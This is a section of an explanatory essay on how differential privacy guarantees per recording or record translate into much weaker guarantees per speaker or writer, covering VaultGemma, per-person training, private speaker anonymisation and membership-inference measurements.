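### From one recording to a whole person

A guarantee for each recording is much weaker for the speaker. By the simplest rule, which Chua and colleagues set out, a guarantee of ε for each record becomes k × ε for a person with k records, because removing the person means removing k records, one at a time, and each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε.

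Suppose a developer trains a speech model on 400 recordings of each speaker, roughly the number in VCTK, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0 for each recording. A test with 1% false alarms can then detect a particular recording at most 1.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. For the speaker, however, ε is 40 (400 × 0.1), and e⁴⁰ is more than 10¹⁷, so the formula gives no useful limit on detecting the speaker. Bringing the speaker's ε down to 1 would require an ε of 0.0025 for each recording. Chua and colleagues note that more precise calculations exist for training with clipping and noise, so the true figure may be below 40. Even at 40, a test may fail to detect the speaker, but the guarantee doesn't rule out detection.

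The same thing happens during training. If a speaker's habit pushes one weight by 0.05C in every recording, and the noise at each step is typically about 0.6C, the push from one recording is a twelfth of the noise. Over 100 steps that use each of the 400 recordings once, the pushes add up to 20C, while the noise partly cancels out and adds up to only about 6C. The noise therefore hides a detail that occurs in one recording but not a habit that recurs in all of them.

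When the unit is a record, the guarantee is also weaker for people who contribute more records and so leave more evidence of their style. In the collection of Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender contributed two records and the most active contributed 5,049. At ε 0.1 per record, the simple rule of multiplying ε by the number of records gives the median sender an ε of 0.2 and the most active one about 505.

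Sometimes developers want to preserve an artist's style. In *Differentially Private Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Noisy Aggregated Embeddings*, Peetathawatchai, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted an image generator to 158 works by one artist, with her consent. Without changing the generator itself, they learned an embedding for each work, which a user could put in a prompt in place of a description of the style. They then averaged the embeddings and added noise.

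With ε at 1 for each work, the generator could still produce pictures in her style. The researchers measured the distance between the generated pictures and her real ones. It was 0.025 for the version that averaged four randomly chosen works, 0.031 for ordinary training without privacy, and 0.065 when the noise had destroyed all information about her art. They say their guarantee covers any individual image but not the artist's whole style. By the simple rule, her own ε is 158.

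### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with clipping and noise. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, with about 518,000 text segments in each batch. Large batches help because the noise stays the same size while the sum of the gradients grows.

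The guarantee is strong for one segment of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A test with a 1% false alarm rate could therefore detect that a given segment was in the training data at most 7.4% of the time. But if one writer contributed 500 columns of one segment each, adding ε across the segments would give the writer a total of 1,000. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy of a segment separately.

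In Google's announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training segment, but can generally provide information that many segments contain. They add that protecting each user would be better where developers can tell which data came from whom. Developers can rarely tell this for web text, since much of it is unsigned, pseudonymous or quoted by someone else.

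In tests, repetition made VaultGemma more likely to copy its training text. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case in which it continued with the next 50. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, describes a similar test on passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from the same family that Google trained without privacy. It once completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that nobody could guess. Copying repeated passages doesn't violate the guarantee. A writer's habits also recur across many segments, so the guarantee allows VaultGemma to learn them too, although neither team tested for this.

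Private training also made VaultGemma less capable. It correctly answered 11% of questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size. Sinha and McKenna compare its overall ability to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in free writing. On a measure of factual accuracy, VaultGemma scored 39.5% on scientific topics, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B.

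### Protecting whole people during training

Developers can make a person the privacy unit by changing the sampling and clipping. In one method that Chua and colleagues tested, the software picks a batch of people instead of records, averages the gradients from several of each person's records, and clips that average before adding noise. The clipping puts the same limit on how far each person can move the weights in one step, whether they have two emails or 5,000.

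The researchers used this method to fine-tune a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the Enron emails. They then measured its perplexity on new emails. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Without differential privacy, perplexity was about 19. With a privacy guarantee for each sender, it rose to 28 at ε = 8 and 33 at ε = 1.

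The loss is large partly because there are fewer people than records. The 240,000 training emails came from about 18,000 senders, so there are fewer other contributions to offset the noise needed to hide one sender. The researchers also tried a simpler method, keeping only a few records from each sender and applying the group rule, but it did slightly worse.

A second experiment used human-written summaries of fewer than 200 books, with each book as a unit. Perplexity was about 27 with privacy, whether ε was 0.5 or 8, and 24 without it. Loosening the guarantee barely helped, so the model may have learned little from the summaries at any of these settings.

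Guarantees for each person are also possible in speech recognition. *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (2023) describes large models that learn from people's recordings without collecting them on a central server. It calls this training viable and reports a guarantee for each user with ε = 7.2 and δ = 10⁻⁹. At that ε, the formula puts no useful limit on a test with 1% false alarms, but a test with one false alarm in 10,000 could detect at most about 13% of users. A speech recogniser doesn't have to reproduce voices, so the loss in quality could be quite different for a model that imitates people.

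### Private speaker anonymisation

Developers can also apply differential privacy to recordings before sharing them, so that no one has to trust the people who train on them. *Differentially Private Speaker Anonymization* (2022) was the first to do this for speech. It adds noise to the pitch and to the features that represent the words, then generates the speech again in someone else's voice. Its guarantee covers only a single frame, a very short slice of sound. The simple rule for a whole recording is to add up the ε of every frame, so 250 frames with an ε of 1 each give an ε of 250.

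*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by protecting the speaker embedding as a whole. The system transcribes a recording, computes an embedding of the voice and changes that embedding, then has a speech synthesiser read the transcript in the new voice. The synthesiser receives nothing else from the original recording, so most of the speaker's rhythm and intonation should disappear too.

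Adding noise to the embedding worked badly. As the researchers lowered ε, which adds more noise, a speaker-verification system matched people less well until ε reached about 2,600. Adding more noise made little further difference, and the synthesiser often produced generic speech until it hit its length limit, so the apparent privacy probably came from broken output. Even around ε 2,500, when everyone said the same words, an attacker who knew the method could match 20% to 30% of the recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate, although the average error rate looked close to chance.

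Choosing another person's voice worked much better. The system compares the speaker's embedding with those of 527 public donors and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(εs/4), where s is the cosine similarity. At ε 4, a donor with a similarity of 0.9 is only about 1.5 times as likely to be picked as one with a similarity of 0.5. Speaker verification did no better than chance up to an ε of about 100, and the speech remained clear and natural throughout, so an operator could choose a much smaller ε with little loss of quality.

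Privacy also depends on whether the system picks a donor for each recording or for each speaker. If it picks a new donor for every recording, each recording adds to the speaker's total ε and weakens the guarantee. At high values of ε, the system repeatedly assigned a speaker's recordings to the same few donors, and the verification error fell from 50% to about 26%. If the system reuses one donor for each speaker, the speaker's total ε stays the same however many recordings there are, but the operator must know which recordings come from the same speaker. The donors get no protection, and listeners hear their real voices.

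Tsaprazlis and colleagues didn't test an attacker who retrains a recogniser on the anonymised speech. They also release the words unchanged, and acknowledge that vocabulary and phrasing can identify a speaker. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, make the same point about transcripts of meetings and calls. They say that rewriting text with differential privacy often damages it badly. Their own method, in which a language model rewrites the text to suppress the author's habits, lowered the F1 score of authorship attribution by 60% to 70% but has no formal privacy guarantee.

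### What a guarantee for each person leaves open

Suppose a developer trains a voice model on recordings of Anna and other people, with a strong differential privacy guarantee (a small ε) for each person. A stranger could still clone Anna's voice from a short clip unless the operator added a measure such as TruS. The same would be true if her recordings were deleted from the training data.

The model can also learn whatever Anna shares with other people. If it trains on thousands of Glaswegians, it will learn a Glaswegian accent whether or not she is among them, and differential privacy is meant to allow that. Small groups get less protection than one person. If 20 people speak a rare dialect and each has an ε of 1, the group's ε is 20, so the model may learn the dialect well enough to distinguish its speakers from other people.

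As with unlearning, quotations and parodies can keep some of Anna's style in data that the developer counts as someone else's. If she writes under five accounts and the developer treats each as a separate person, her ε is five times as large. Chua and colleagues had a similar problem with the book summaries, where they had to protect books rather than authors because the data didn't include author names.

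A guarantee also covers only the stage of training that used differential privacy. As Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out, private fine-tuning doesn't protect what a model memorised in pre-training. It has no effect on other companies' models either, so one trained on Anna's columns without differential privacy might still name her from a new, unsigned draft.

Defenders of differential privacy can reply that these objections go beyond its guarantee, which bounds what one person's participation adds, whatever form the trait takes. Unlike unlearning, differential privacy doesn't require anyone to define style, list a person's habits or decide where style ends and content begins. If a model trained without Anna's data would produce the same accent, her participation didn't expose her. Peetathawatchai and colleagues describe a related standard in copyright, which compares a model with one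 that never had access to the work.

This reply is strongest when the risk is that a model will name someone. Suppose a model trained without Anna's data would attach her obscure username to a new comment once in a million tries. If the guarantee covers each person at ε = 8 and δ is negligible, a model trained on her comments would do so at most about 3,000 times in a million, or 0.3%. Even a fairly loose guarantee could therefore prevent the kind of recognition that Desai and colleagues found among Reddit users. It would do much less for a famous columnist whom others quote constantly. If a model trained without her columns would name her 20% of the time, an ε of 8 puts no useful limit on how often a model trained on them would name her.

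### Measurements before and after private training

Nobody appears to have measured how well a generative model can name people, or imitate them from memory, before and after differentially private training. The closest experiments measure membership inference, where a score of 0.5 in the table is chance.

| Model | ε | Score without privacy | Score with privacy | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
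| Voice generator, Cai and colleagues | 4 | 0.98 (AUC) | 0.53 | – |
| Language model, Kandpal and colleagues | 2 | 0.88 (AUC) | 0.65 | Loss on new emails rose from 2.43 to 2.77 |
| Speaker recogniser, Chen and colleagues | 398 | 0.91 (accuracy) | 0.52 | Equal error rate rose from 6.6% to 17.3% |

With differentially private training, Cai and colleagues' tests for whether a speaker or a single recording was in the fine-tuning data fell almost to chance. They note that such training usually makes the output worse, but give no quality scores for the private models. A model that had learned almost nothing from the fine-tuning data would produce the same test results. If ε covered one recording, as it usually does with this method, the guarantee for a speaker with 200 recordings would be far too weak to explain the speaker result.

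Kandpal and colleagues applied differential privacy to each email rather than to each sender. Private training lowered the AUC, but not to chance level. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of senders detected rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. Those percentages represent only a handful of people, so the rise may be random, but the results provide no evidence that a per-email guarantee protected the most recognisable senders.

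Chen and colleagues' experiment with speaker recognisers shows that noise can defeat a test even at an ε of 398, which formally guarantees almost nothing. The test did little better than guessing, but the recogniser made more than twice as many errors on new speakers. Adding enough noise to lower ε to 3.9 raised the recogniser's error rate to 28%, which is too high for most uses. Clipping without noise reduced quality only slightly, but the test was still right 84% of the time.

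*Sotto Voce* (2022) comes closest to measuring a trace of how one person speaks. Its speech recogniser was trained on data that included spontaneous speech from only one person, known as JB. After ordinary training, the model was likely to transcribe JB unusually well, which could reveal that JB's speech was in the training data. After private training, JB no longer stood out. The researchers used an ε of 100 for every training step, which they don't recommend. This is too weak to give a meaningful guarantee, so the protection again came from the noise. The private model transcribed JB poorly, perhaps only because it had learned little about how JB speaks.
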